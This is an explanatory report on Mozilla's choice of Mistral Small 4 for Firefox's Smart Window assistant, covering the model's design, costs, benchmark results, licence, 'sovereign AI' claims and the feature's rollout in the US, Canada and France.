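Mistral AI's technical description, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists 6.5 billion active parameters per token, about 5.5% of the total. That is more than the roughly 3% implied by using four of 128 experts, because every token also passes through some shared parts of the network. The release post rounds the figure to 6 billion, or 8 billion with the layers that turn text into numbers and back.

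This design saves computing but not memory. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so a server has to keep all 119 billion parameters loaded. The least powerful setups that Mistral AI lists use Nvidia data-center hardware. Mistral AI also offers a compressed version, but warns that it performs worse on long texts. At four bits per parameter, it would still need about 60 GB of memory, more than most laptops have. Few people could therefore run Mistral Small 4 on their own computer as a custom model.

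### Long texts, images and reasoning

The model's context can hold about 256,000 tokens, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, equates to about 384 A4 pages. Smart Window is unlikely to fill it. In the spring code, Firefox sent the model roughly 2,500 tokens from each web page, so about a hundred web pages would fit.

Mistral Small 4 can also read images, but the tools in the spring code return only text. Unless Mozilla has changed this, the assistant cannot read a restaurant menu that a website shows only as a photo.

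Developers can set the model's reasoning effort to "none" or "high". On the high setting, Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 14.5 seconds before the answer began, compared with 1.6 seconds without reasoning.

Mozilla has not announced which setting Smart Window uses. The fast setting seems much more likely, because few people would wait 15 seconds for a summary to start. Most of the model's prominent test results come from the reasoning setting, so they may not reflect how it performs in Smart Window.

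### What the license allows

Mistral released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The company calls it "fully open source", but the release post offers only the weights.

Mozilla has used the term "open source" inconsistently. In March 2026, it wrote that an earlier Mistral Small was not fully open source, because Mistral had released neither the training code nor the data. In September, it less accurately described the partnership as offering an "open-source AI model alternative".

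The license is still useful because it lets Mozilla run the model elsewhere if Mistral raises its price or stops offering it. Mozilla might have to set up the servers itself, though, because in November Artificial Analysis listed only one company selling online access to the model.

### What one summary costs

Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Mistral AI still listed the same price in November 2026.

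When someone asks Smart Window to summarize a web page, the spring design calls the model twice. The model requests the page's text in the first call and writes the summary in the second. The example below assumes a system prompt of 2,700 tokens (the estimated length of Qwen's), 100 tokens for the question and details such as the date, 2,500 tokens of page text, a 50-token tool call and a 300-token summary.

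| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting the page | 2,800 | 50 | $0.00045 |
| Writing the summary | 5,350 | 300 | $0.00098 |
| Total | 8,150 | 350 | $0.00143 |

At this rate, a dollar pays for about 700 summaries. Input makes up about 85% of the cost, mostly because Firefox sends the system prompt twice. If the model also produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, the cost would almost double.

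These are list prices, and Mozilla may pay less. Mistral Small 4 is more expensive than the older Mistral Small that Mozilla uses on phones. At the prices Mozilla gave for November 2025, the same work would cost about $0.0009 with the older model.

### Mistral's test results and independent ones

In its release post, Mistral AI compared the model, with reasoning turned on, to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several of Alibaba's Qwen models on three tests. AA LCR measures reasoning over long documents, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and AIME25 comes from a 2025 mathematics competition for American high school students.

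Mistral AI reported that its model matched or beat gpt-oss-120b on all three benchmarks, with much shorter output. On AA LCR, the model scored 0.72 with about 1,600 characters of output, while the Qwen models needed about 6,000 characters for a similar score. Short answers suit a sidebar, which has little room for text, and they cost less to produce.

Artificial Analysis, which created AA LCR, got a much lower score of 44.7% for the same model, according to its April 2026 data republished in Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*. Differences in settings or grading might explain the gap, but the published results don't show whether they do. The independent score deserves more trust because Artificial Analysis tests many companies' models and does not sell this one.

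Results without reasoning were lower still, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)*:

| Test by Artificial Analysis, spring 2026 | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Intelligence Index | 26.9 | 18.6 |
| Long documents (AA LCR) | 44.7% | 21.3% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| Using tools in simulated customer service (Tau2) | 41.2% | 18.4% |

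If Smart Window uses the fast setting, the right-hand column applies. The tool-use result is the most worrying, because a browser assistant has to decide when to search the history and which pages to open. But customer service tests require a model to follow complicated rules through a long conversation. Asking Firefox for a list of open tabs is much easier, so Smart Window could work well despite a poor score.

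Mistral AI also claims that the model finishes requests in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3, or handles three times as many per second. The two figures come from different setups, one tuned for speed and the other for serving many people at once, so Mozilla could not expect both improvements together.

### Where it stands in late 2026

By late 2026, Mistral Small 4 was far behind the strongest models. The table shows its scores on successive versions of the Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

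| Index version | Period in 2026 | Mistral Small 4, with reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Spring | 27 | 33 | Gemma 4 31B: 39 |
| 4.1.1 | Early September | 20 | – | Grok 4.3: 38 |
| 4.3 | September to October | 11 | 12 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| 5.0 | November | 4 | 4 | Mistral Large 4: 26 |

The model's score fell between March and November because Artificial Analysis kept changing its tests, and the later ones were much harder for models like this. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that score changes between versions of the index can come from the tests as well as the models, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

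Mistral Small 4's score of 27 in March was good by Mistral's own standards. The launch note from Artificial Analysis, which OKX reposted, put the model 12 points above Mistral Small 3.2 and four above the much larger Mistral Large 3. But other open-weight models already scored higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 31B a score of 39 in April, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 33, according to Design for Online's *OpenAI*.

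In early September, Mistral Small 4 scored 20 with reasoning and 12 without on Artificial Analysis' index, according to the company's *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*. Its *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* lists a score of 11 with reasoning on the next version of the index. The two leading models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 53 on that version.

Mistral now has a much stronger model, Mistral Large 4, but it was not publicly available when Mozilla made its choice. Artificial Analysis reported its release on 6 October, three weeks after the Mozilla partnership. Large 4 is also slower. It averaged 14.8 minutes per test task on its medium setting, compared with 1.7 minutes for Small 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

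The index is at best a rough guide to how well a model suits Smart Window. Coding and science make up half of version 5.0, but few people need a browser sidebar to write software or run scientific workflows. The other half covers professional work and general knowledge, which are closer to what users ask for.

### Why a browser maker might want a cheap model

Smart Window is free, so every question costs Mozilla money. At the price in the example, a million summaries a day would cost about $520,000 a year.

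Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models, cost $1.10 per test task on its low-effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*. Mistral Small 4 cost about $0.02 per task on nearly the same version of the index. These tasks are much longer than a page summary, but if the cost ratio were similar for Smart Window, using Opus 5 would bring Mozilla's annual bill to over $25 million. Mozilla would probably have to charge users or lower the daily limit on chats.

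Speed also matters because a history question may need several calls to the model, and each one adds to the wait. In October, Mistral Small 4 produced about 179 tokens per second, while Claude Opus 5 produced 57 on its medium setting.

The extra ability would often be wasted. To summarize an article or find a return policy, the model mainly has to read the text in front of it, not solve physics problems or remember obscure facts. A stronger model should help more with unclear questions, comparisons across several shops, and pages that contain hidden instructions, so the savings mean worse results for users on those tasks.

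The most relevant comparison is with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Mistral Small 4 apparently replaced. In November, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same score of 4 and listed the same price per token, but measured an average cost of $0.35 per task, against $0.04 for Mistral Small 4. OpenAI's model also took 6.4 minutes per task, almost four times as long as Mistral's. Mozilla thus seems to get similar quality faster and for less money.

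This comparison calls for caution because both scores are so close to zero that the index can hardly separate the models, and because the averages don't show whether a model finished quickly through efficiency or by giving up early. The older version of the index, where the scores were 11 and 12, is somewhat more informative, and Mistral's model also cost much less per task on that version.

Low cost alone does not explain why Mozilla picked Mistral, because stronger models were available at similar prices per token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* gave OpenAI's Luna a score of 38 in September, and Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. But it used far more tokens than Mistral's model, so it cost $0.18 per task, about nine times as much.

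Gemma 4 31B would have been a stronger open-weight choice on the spring results, but Google makes it. Replacing OpenAI's model with Gemma would have given Google two of the three presets, which would have conflicted with Mozilla's effort to reduce its dependence on Google.

### Mozilla's stated reason

Mozilla wrote on 16 September that it selected Mistral Small 4 after evaluating it in the Smart Window beta. Mozilla called the model's multilingual performance "an important part of the fit". This makes sense for a launch in France, where an assistant has to understand French questions, read French pages and often combine them with English ones.

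Mozilla released no figures with this claim and did not name the languages it tested. The evaluation may well have been thorough, but outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral Small 4 was clearly better than Qwen or Gemini in French, slightly better, or only good enough.

### How good is it in other languages?

Mistral's model card says the model supports dozens of languages and names eleven: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. The list includes French and German, the main languages besides English in Smart Window's first European markets. But the card does not give scores for individual languages, and "supports" could mean anything from fluent writing to barely adequate answers.

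The Intelligence Index does not fill this gap because it is mainly an English-language test. Artificial Analysis measures multilingual performance separately, in *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*. The top five models for French on that index come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with scores of 93 or 94. All five are large models, so Mistral Small 4's absence from the top five does not show that it is bad at French.

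Mistral says in its partnership announcement that it is fine-tuning its models on "regional languages and dialects" so that answers reflect local nuances. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. Mozilla describes multilingual and multicultural tuning as "a core model feature".

Mistral's statement is about its models in general and does not name Mistral Small 4, any dialect, or any test of the results. In November, Mistral's documentation still listed the version from March, so there is no sign of a new public version tuned for the partnership. Mistral could have made a special version for Firefox, but neither company has announced one.

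A simple test would be the word "dépanneur", which means a repairman in France but a convenience store in Quebec. When someone in Montreal asks for the nearest dépanneur, an assistant with the user's location should look for a shop. Smart Window can add the user's city to the prompt, which may help any of its models get this right. A fair test would therefore give all three presets the same questions and location, and have speakers of each dialect judge the answers.

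### The earlier choice on the iPhone

Mozilla had already chosen an earlier Mistral Small for its phone feature, Shake to Summarize, after comparing five models. Mozilla's *Use Firefox to summarize webpages* identifies the version as Mistral Small 3.1 and lists a limit of five summaries a day.

Mozilla compared the candidates' speed by measuring how long each model took to start answering and how many tokens per second it then produced. It reasoned that a summary is pointless if generating it takes as long as reading the article.

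Google's Gemini ranked first on quality, but Mozilla chose Mistral Small, which was much cheaper. Mozilla published the quality scores only as charts and gave just the ranking in its text. In the same account, published four days before Mistral released Small 4, Mozilla concluded that the best model is the one that fits the task, the budget and the company's commitment to open source. It could have made much the same argument for Small 4.

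When someone shakes an iPhone 15 Pro or later running iOS 26 to get a summary, Apple's own AI writes it on the device. For other phones, Mozilla's servers generate the summary with Mistral Small.

Mozilla later brought the feature to Android in English and to iPhones in six more languages, including French and German, according to its announcement *Firefox’s Shake to Summarize expands to Android and new languages on iOS*. Having used a Mistral model for languages other than English may have made Mozilla more confident about using one in France. The announcement gives the page limit as 5,000 words, rather than the 5,000 tokens in the earlier account. In English, 5,000 words is roughly 6,700 tokens, so Mozilla either raised the limit or described it loosely.

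## What did Mozilla and Mistral agree, and do their claims hold up?

Mozilla and Mistral announced their partnership on 16 September 2026 in two posts that describe it differently. Neither post includes the contract, so outsiders have to infer its terms from the posts, Mozilla's help and privacy pages, and the product itself.

Three French researchers started Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. The company mainly serves businesses and governments, and its customers include Airbus and HSBC, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It also has a consumer chatbot, which it renamed from Le Chat to Vibe in May 2026.

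Mistral is small next to Google but well funded. Eight days before the Mozilla announcement, it raised €3 billion. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported that this nearly doubled its valuation, to more than €21 billion. A European Commission fund helped lead the round, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). American investors, including Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, also took part.

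### Two descriptions of one deal

According to Mistral's post, Smart Window "is now powered by Mistral models", which on its own would suggest that Mistral had taken over the whole assistant. Two sentences later, the post uses the weaker and more accurate wording that Mistral "will help power" Smart Window in France and North America. The post does not name a model or mention another company's models.

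Mozilla describes a smaller change, in which Mistral Small 4 becomes "a new AI model" for users in the United States and Canada, and the beta opens to users in France with French-language support. Users everywhere can still choose other models.

Mozilla's description fits the product better. Mistral Small 4 is one of three presets, and models from Google and Alibaba reportedly handle form filling and page alerts. Firefox may also use Mistral outside that preset. In August, one tester reported that a test version used Mistral for searches while a custom model was connected. If Firefox still does this, "help power" is a fair summary, but "powered by" is an exaggeration either way. The post on Mistral's site carries both companies' names, so Mozilla shares responsibility for it.

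### What the companies left out

| Term | What the two posts disclose |
|---|---|
| Model | Mistral Small 4, named only by Mozilla |
| Payment | Nothing, in either direction |
| Duration | Nothing |
| Exclusivity | Smart Window keeps other companies' models; nothing on whether Mistral may supply other browsers |
| Default status | Nothing definite; Mozilla can "recommend" Mistral |
| Host and country | Nothing |
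| Data | Mistral agrees to zero data retention |

Neither company seems to have filled these gaps since.

Mozilla might pay Mistral for each token like any other customer, or Mistral might offer a discount or pay to be included in Firefox, as Google pays to be its default search engine. The sums could be small. At list prices, a million page summaries a day would cost roughly $520,000 a year. That is about 0.015% of what Mistral had just raised, so it could afford to provide them free for the publicity.

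Whether Mozilla pays Mistral or Mistral pays Mozilla matters more than the amount. Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, had said that the company had no incentive to push one model over another, which would no longer be true if Mistral were paying for its place in Smart Window. There is no evidence that it is, but neither post settles the question.

The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone run the model, so Mozilla did not need a partnership to use it. The two companies had also worked together before, as Mozilla's list of service providers in December 2025 included Mistral as a provider of "AI-based features". The new agreement therefore probably covers things the license does not, such as hosting, data handling and joint publicity.

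#### Recommended or default?

Belfiore (2026) reported in *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe* that Mistral's model was becoming the recommended option in the United States and Canada. Mozilla's post is vaguer. Mozilla wrote that it can recommend Mistral, which could mean that it already does or only that it could. Belfiore may have had more information from the companies, or may have interpreted that line.

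A recommended model may not be the default, which applies when the user hasn't chosen one. Users can ignore a recommendation during setup, but it could still have a large effect, because most people have no opinion about the three models and will probably take the one Mozilla suggests.

#### Where does the model run?

Mistral probably runs the model itself. Its promise not to retain data would make little sense if it never received any, and in November Artificial Analysis found only one company selling online access to Mistral Small 4. Mistral's documentation gives some further support, since in July it listed four Mistral models as available on Google's Vertex AI service and Small 4 was not among them. But the newest model on that list was from August 2025, so the list may have been out of date.

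The main reason for doubt is that Mozilla has used Google's cloud before. A copy of the setup instructions for the Mozilla proxy tells developers to supply a credential for Google's Vertex AI. When Mozilla tested models for Shake to Summarize, it ran every candidate there, including two from Mistral. Mozilla could run its own copy of Small 4 on servers rented from Google, since the model's weights are public.

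The country where Firefox users' questions are processed is harder to guess. Mistral raised money in March 2026 to build data centers near Paris and in Sweden, but neither post contains a promise to process the questions there. Mozilla's privacy notice refers to a "third-party large language model" without naming a host or a country.

### Does the deal increase competition?

Mozilla warns that a few companies with closed models could come to control the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them. Enzor-DeMeo said people should not be "chained to one company's self-serving pipeline".

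This worry is reasonable. In 2025, Google built its Gemini assistant into Chrome, Microsoft added a Copilot mode to Edge, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser designed around its own chatbot. In each case the browser's owner also supplied the assistant. Google owned the most of the three, with its own search engine, model and cloud service as well. The companies may have loosened these arrangements since launch.

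Every major browser had an AI sidebar by the spring of 2026, according to *Firefox Beta Adds AI 'Smart Window' with Three Model Options*. Firefox had offered one with several companies' chatbots since February 2025, so the same source is wrong to say that Firefox was the last to get one.

Other browsers offered a choice of models before Smart Window did. Brave's assistant, Leo, let users pick from several companies' models or connect their own. Brave made a Mistral model Leo's default in January 2024, more than two and a half years before the Mozilla deal. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, let paying subscribers choose between models from several companies.

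Chrome is not completely closed either, since its users can install other companies' assistants, such as Anthropic's, as extensions. But few people look for an alternative to something that already works, so a built-in assistant has a big advantage. Mozilla's financial accounts are good evidence of this, because Google would not pay so much to be Firefox's default search engine if users readily switched.

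Smart Window therefore does offer more choice than an assistant tied to one company, but the partnership did not create that choice. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, had promised in November 2025 that users would be able to pick their model, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Firefox Enters AI Browser Race With New Opt-In Mode* reported. Smart Window seems to have had three presets from three companies both before and after the deal.

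The deal gave Mistral OpenAI's place among the three companies whose models Smart Window offers, which should help competition a little because Mistral is smaller. Mozilla chooses the three companies, so it is also a gatekeeper, though a less self-interested one than a browser maker with its own model to promote.

The effect on the market as a whole will be small. Even if every Firefox user opened a Smart Window and chose Mistral, about 96% of desktop browsing would still happen elsewhere, based on the November 2025 figures. Smart Window is also only an optional beta in three countries.

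A better argument for Mozilla is that Smart Window's users can switch models without starting again. Firefox keeps chats and memories on the user's computer, and every preset can use the memories. If each model maker kept its own notes about users, someone who moved from Google's model to Mistral's would have to start again. Keeping memories in Firefox makes it hard for any model maker to lock users in, but it ties them more closely to Firefox, because another browser would not have those memories.

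### Is it open source?

Mozilla's post calls the model open source, but by the usual standard it is not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires a developer to release three things:

- the model's weights;
- the code used to train and run it;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent model.

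Mistral has released only the weights, a distinction that Mozilla made in March about the older Mistral Small but dropped in September.

Researchers can test the model without Mistral's permission, but without the training data, nobody outside Mistral can check which websites or books it learned from, or how much of the text was in French.

Mistral also claims in its post that it has released open-weight frontier models since its first release. That is true of many of its models but not all. Willison (2026) noted that Mistral had not released the weights of Magistral Medium. The license for another model, Devstral 2, excludes any company with revenue above $20 million a month. Mozilla's revenue in recent years has been well over that limit, so it would need a separate agreement to use Devstral 2.

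Mistral Small 4 has no such restriction, but a model that replaces it in Smart Window might. Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October under its own license, which could give Mozilla less freedom than it has now if it upgraded to that model.

The swap did not make Smart Window more open either, because OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b under the same Apache 2.0 license.

"Frontier" is also generous. Willison estimated in October that Large 4 had brought Mistral back to "maybe about 6 months behind the frontier". That is respectable for a company of Mistral's size, but Smart Window uses the much weaker Small 4.

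### What does "sovereign" mean here?

Mistral also presents the deal as "putting sovereign AI in everyone's hands". In its post, Mozilla calls Mistral European but never uses the word "sovereign". Rudra noticed the same difference in the two companies' pitches.

When it announced its funding, Mistral defined sovereignty as keeping control of data, models, computing power and the systems in use. It wrote this definition for organizations, but if everyone is to have sovereign AI, it is fair to apply it to a person using Firefox.

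| Mistral's condition | Smart Window with Mistral Small 4 | Smart Window with a model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data stays within the owner's boundaries | No, the text goes to Mozilla and the model's host | Mostly, though web searches still leave the computer |
| The owner can control and customize the model | No, except through memories | Yes |
| Computing power is private and predictable | No, Mozilla shares it among users and sets a daily limit | Yes |
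| The owner can control and audit the system | Partly, since the browser's code is public but the servers are closed | Mostly |

By this definition, the Mistral preset fails three of the four conditions and partly meets the other. A business that runs the same model, Mistral Small 4, on its own servers could meet all four, but Firefox users don't get the control that Mistral considers essential.

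Someone who wants sovereignty would also prefer a technical guarantee to a promise of zero data retention. *Two Years of Building AI in Firefox* (2025) reports that some Nvidia chips can protect data from the server's operator while a model processes it, often slowing the model by less than 5%, but that the standard way of connecting to hosted models does not support this. Neither company's post mentions such protection.

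#### A French model behind an American proxy

"Sovereign" can also refer to a country or region, and in Europe it often means relying less on American technology. In Smart Window, a French user's question first goes to a server run by Mozilla, an American organization. American courts can order a company to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. If Mozilla keeps no chats, it would have few to hand over, but it does hold account details and usage statistics.

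If the question needs a web search, the query may go to another American company, the search provider Exa. Fast Company Middle East's *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox* reported that Mozilla has a separate deal with Exa. In the spring code, Google's model also created users' memories, and Mozilla has not announced a change. Choosing Mistral therefore replaces only one of the foreign companies in the chain.

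Choosing Mistral still makes a difference for French users if Mistral runs the model on its own servers in Europe, because the company generating the answers is then subject to French law and less exposed to US government orders. EU privacy law already protected these users, since it applies to Mozilla when it offers them a service. For American users, the argument about nationality counts against Mistral, because choosing it adds a foreign company to the service.

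The partnership better fits a looser meaning of sovereignty. In March 2026, Mozilla agreed to work with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, on "open source and sovereign AI capabilities". Mila (2026) described the goal as AI that gives "people, institutions, and nations real choices". Adding Mistral brings Smart Window somewhat closer to that goal, because none of its original three models came from a European company. French users now have a European option, though they don't control how it runs.

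### Is it built for local languages?

The evidence for the language claims is thin, since neither company has published test results or announced a special version of the model for Firefox. Mozilla says the companies did more than adapt "an English-first experience for a new market", but the browser feature, at least, appears to have been English-first. Mozilla tested Smart Window in English in North America for months before adding official French support. Any tuning of the model specific to this deal would have to be in Mozilla's instructions to the model or in a version the companies have kept private.

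Some press coverage makes the claim sound better established than it is. Rudra wrote that the language support "isn't some half-baked job" and that Mistral had tuned the model on regional languages and dialects, but the article includes no test of this. *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入* (2026), from the Japanese software news site 窓の杜, describes Mistral as a company that emphasizes languages other than English. That is a fair account of Mistral's strategy, but it doesn't show how well the model performs in those languages.

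So far, the companies have shown only that French users can get the assistant in French. Mozilla could support the larger claim most quickly by publishing the scores from its own multilingual evaluation.

### What each side gets

Mistral wrote that it has traditionally focused on businesses and that partners like Firefox help it reach consumers. But it gets less from these consumers than from users of its own chatbot. Mozilla handles the accounts and puts its own name on the assistant. Mistral also agreed not to keep the chats, so it can't train later models on them. The remaining benefits are publicity, more use of its model and perhaps some revenue.

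Mozilla gets an inexpensive model and a well-known French partner for its launch in France. Unlike Google, Mistral does not compete with Firefox. If Google changed its terms, Mozilla would already have another model working in Smart Window, although Mistral could not replace the search revenue Mozilla gets from Google.

Mozilla also needs new users. In BDM's *Nous devons donner aux internautes une raison de redécouvrir Firefox* (2026), an interview about the browser's redesign, Varma's main message was that Firefox must give people a reason to rediscover it. Mistral's model alone is unlikely to be that reason, because anyone can use Mistral's chatbot in Chrome. Firefox has to attract users through what it adds to the model, mainly access to their tabs and browsing history.

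## Where is Smart Window available, and when do the UK and Germany get it?

As of early December 2026, Smart Window is available in the United States, Canada and France. In its September announcement, Mistral said it expected the United Kingdom and Germany "to follow later this year", but neither country seems to have it yet. The latest evidence dates from 23 November, so it may have launched there since.

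### The rollout so far

Smart Window is a beta feature in the ordinary version of Firefox, so people in the three countries do not need Firefox Beta to use it. Firefox Beta is a test version of the whole browser for people who want to try changes early.

| Date in 2026 | Firefox version | Countries | Languages | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Nightly test versions | No list published | Not stated | Unfinished, for testers |
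| March | 149, test version | No list published | Not stated | Users had to change experimental settings |
| April | 150 | US, Canada | English | Limited beta with a waitlist |
| 1 September | 155 | US, Canada, France | English, and French by 16 September at the latest | Open to everyone there, in stages |
| 16 September | No new version named | US, Canada, France | English, French | Mistral Small 4 announced as a new model |
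| 24 September | No new version named | US, Canada, France | English, French | Still reaching users gradually, with a waitlist elsewhere |

Nightly is a version of Firefox that Mozilla rebuilds daily for testers. In the early build that Windows Report tried, the box on the new tab had Ask, Search and Go buttons, but only Search worked. By 10 March, Smart Window had memories, @ mentions and a list of past chats, according to Mozilla's *AI Controls These Weeks in Firefox Issue 196* (2026). A test version of Firefox 149 also included Smart Window, but *Firefox Beta Adds AI 'Smart Window' with Three Model Options* reported that it was off by default.

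The public beta began with Firefox 150 in April, probably on the 21st. Mozilla's terms of use have that date, which is four weeks after Firefox 149 came out on 24 March, the usual gap between releases at the time. Access was limited at first, and the reviewer for It's FOSS had only recently got in when the review appeared on 27 May.

Firefox 155 opened the beta to "all users" in the three countries on 1 September, according to Mozilla's release notes. North Americans who had been waiting since April could now try it. Linuxiac ran a headline on 24 September describing Smart Window as expanding in beta, but the article lists the same three countries, so there was no second expansion that month.

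### What France got, and what North America got

French users received Smart Window, French-language support and a Mistral model within a few weeks. Americans and Canadians already had Smart Window, so the partnership only gave them a new model.

Smart Window launched in France about two weeks before the partnership announcement. *Firefox 155 brings Smart Window to US, fixes Linux sleep bug* (Sneddon, 2026), published the day Firefox 155 came out, listed models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google but did not mention Mistral. The first French users therefore seem to have started with the same three models as everyone else.

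Mozilla had prepared the two changes together. Mozilla's *Firefox 155 release information* (2026), a page for the volunteers and staff who answer users' questions, covers both in a single entry, "Smart window expansion to France and Mistral update". The model may have been late, or Mozilla may have held it back for the joint announcement. Mozilla could add the model without releasing a new version of Firefox, because the browser gets its list of models from Remote Settings.

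Exactly when Smart Window began to work in French is less clear. The notes for Firefox 155 mention France but not the French language, and Mozilla announced "official French-language support" on 16 September. The tab organizer did not support French until Firefox 160, on 10 November, and form filling and page alerts started in English in the United States and Canada.

### The United Kingdom and Germany

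The joint post on Mistral's website names the UK and Germany, while Mozilla's own post of the same day mentions only "additional European expansion later this year". The difference probably means little, because Mozilla put its name on both posts. Before the French launch, a Mozilla employee had also given the same plan in more detail in a reply in the forum thread started by bkidane: France in September, the UK and Germany later in the year, and other major European markets in 2027.

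France did arrive in September, but there is no sign of the next two countries:

- On 24 September, Linuxiac reported that people outside the three countries could only join a waitlist.
- On 7 October, Mozilla updated its roadmap, which lists planned Smart Window features but no new countries.
- On 28 October, Schäfer (2026), in *Mozilla Firefox 159*, told readers of the German technology site ComputerBase about the new page alerts and warned that it could take a while for everyone to get them. The article does not report a German launch.
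- On 23 November, Borisov (2026), in *Mozilla Firefox 161 Adds Per-Site VPN Settings and Classic Themes*, went through the changes in that version without mentioning Smart Window.

Firefox 161 officially came out the next day, according to MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026).

None of this proves that the British and German launches have not happened. Reporters leave things out, and Mozilla may be able to switch on Smart Window in another country without releasing a new version. But Mozilla put the French launch first in its release notes, scheduled changes to its help pages and promoted the launch again two weeks later, so either launch would probably be similarly easy to notice.

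The help page also lists US English, Canadian English and French as the language editions of Firefox that have Smart Window. British English and German are separate editions, so Mozilla would have to add both or relax the language requirement. Adding British English should take little work. German takes more, because Mozilla has to translate the feature and will presumably want to check how well each model answers in German.

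Firefox moved to two releases a month with version 155, and new versions have come out every two weeks since. If Mozilla keeps to that schedule, the next two are due on 8 and 22 December. Mozilla tied the launches in North America and France to new versions. If it does so again, the December releases are its last two chances to meet the 2026 target. Neither company has named a month, so a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

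Neither company has explained why France came before the UK, where Mozilla could have launched in English. Mozilla does not always launch features in France before the UK. Its *More reasons to love Firefox* announced that the browser's free VPN, which hides a user's IP address from websites, would launch in March in the United States, France, Germany and the UK at the same time.

British users may also get fewer features than Americans at first, as happened in France with form filling and page alerts.

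### Why Smart Window may be missing in a listed country

Firefox users in France can have the latest version and still not have Smart Window, because Mozilla is releasing it in stages. In this "progressive roll out", as Mozilla calls it, the browser already contains the feature's code, but Mozilla turns it on for some users before others. Mozilla explains in the Firefox 155 release notes that this provides early feedback and helps it catch bugs before a feature reaches everyone.

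If Mozilla started with 20% of French users, for example, two colleagues with identical computers and the same version of Firefox could see different menus, and reinstalling the browser might not help. Mozilla has not published the actual percentages for Smart Window or a timetable for raising them.

Mozilla's support page for Firefox 155 includes two examples of this kind of control from other parts of the browser. One was a 20% trial of a new address bar gesture on the iPhone. The other was a networking change that stopped some websites from loading on certain company networks. Mozilla temporarily reversed that change through Nimbus, its system for running experiments and switching features on or off remotely. This control gives Mozilla good reason to release an AI assistant gradually, since a serious fault would affect fewer people and Mozilla might be able to stop it within hours.

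Mozilla also releases individual features in stages, so a person may have Smart Window but not, for example, page alerts, which Mozilla began releasing gradually in Firefox 159. According to Schäfer, users start an alert by typing `/watch` in the chat, so typing it is also a simple way to check whether they have the feature.

Mozilla has not always been clear about Smart Window's availability. A forum user named Wisehands updated to Firefox 159, read about the new Smart Window features on Mozilla's "What's New" page, and spent a long time searching the browser's settings for them. Wisehands concluded that the release was gradual and asked Mozilla to label such features clearly. Wisehands did not mention a country, so may have been somewhere Smart Window had not launched.

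The Firefox 155 release notes do have such a label, but the same entry opens with the announcement that Smart Window is available to all users in three countries, and many people will stop reading before they reach the label.

#### Country and language

Access to Smart Window depends on both the user's country and the browser's language. Someone using the French edition of Firefox in Brussels is excluded because Belgium isn't a supported country. Someone using the British English edition in Toronto is also excluded if Mozilla applies the language rule strictly. Someone using Firefox in French in Montreal should meet both conditions, although in its announcement Mozilla promised French-language support only to users in France.

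Mozilla does not explain how Smart Window determines a user's country. Firefox normally estimates it from the IP address, so a traveler or VPN user could get an unexpected result.

#### The waitlist

The waitlist for early access is now mainly useful to people outside the three countries, because Mozilla has opened the beta to everyone inside them. Joining does not guarantee access by any particular date. The sign-up page, Mozilla's *Built for getting stuff done*, requires the latest version of Firefox and works only on a computer.

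People in a listed country can turn the feature on from the same page. Before the French launch, a Mozilla employee told forum users in the United States and Canada that if they could not see Smart Window, they probably had to enable it on that page first.

| Possible reason | What to do |
|---|---|
| Firefox is older than version 150, or 155 in France | Update the browser |
| The device is a phone or tablet | Use a computer, since there is no mobile version |
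| Firefox is in another language | Switch to US English, Canadian English or French |
| The user has not enabled Smart Window | Open Mozilla's Smart Window page in Firefox and sign in |
| The user has blocked AI features | Unblock Smart Window under AI controls in the settings |
| The staged release has not reached this user | Keep Firefox up to date and wait |
| The country is not on the list | Join the waitlist |

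The block on AI features is easy to forget if the user set it months ago, before Smart Window launched in their country.

Smart Window can also become unavailable after someone has started using it. According to Mozilla, Firefox then opens a Classic Window, even for people who had set Smart Window as their default, and hides or disables that setting.

### When will the beta end?

Mozilla has not announced a date for general release. The help page calls Smart Window an "early beta", and the October roadmap does not include a date for the end of testing. The words "all users" in the notes for Firefox 155 meant only that anyone in the three countries could try the beta.

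Mozilla plans to add other major European markets in 2027, which suggests that the rollout will last well into next year. This does not indicate when the beta will end, because Mozilla could declare the product finished in North America while still adding countries in Europe. Mozilla has not announced plans for countries outside those two regions.
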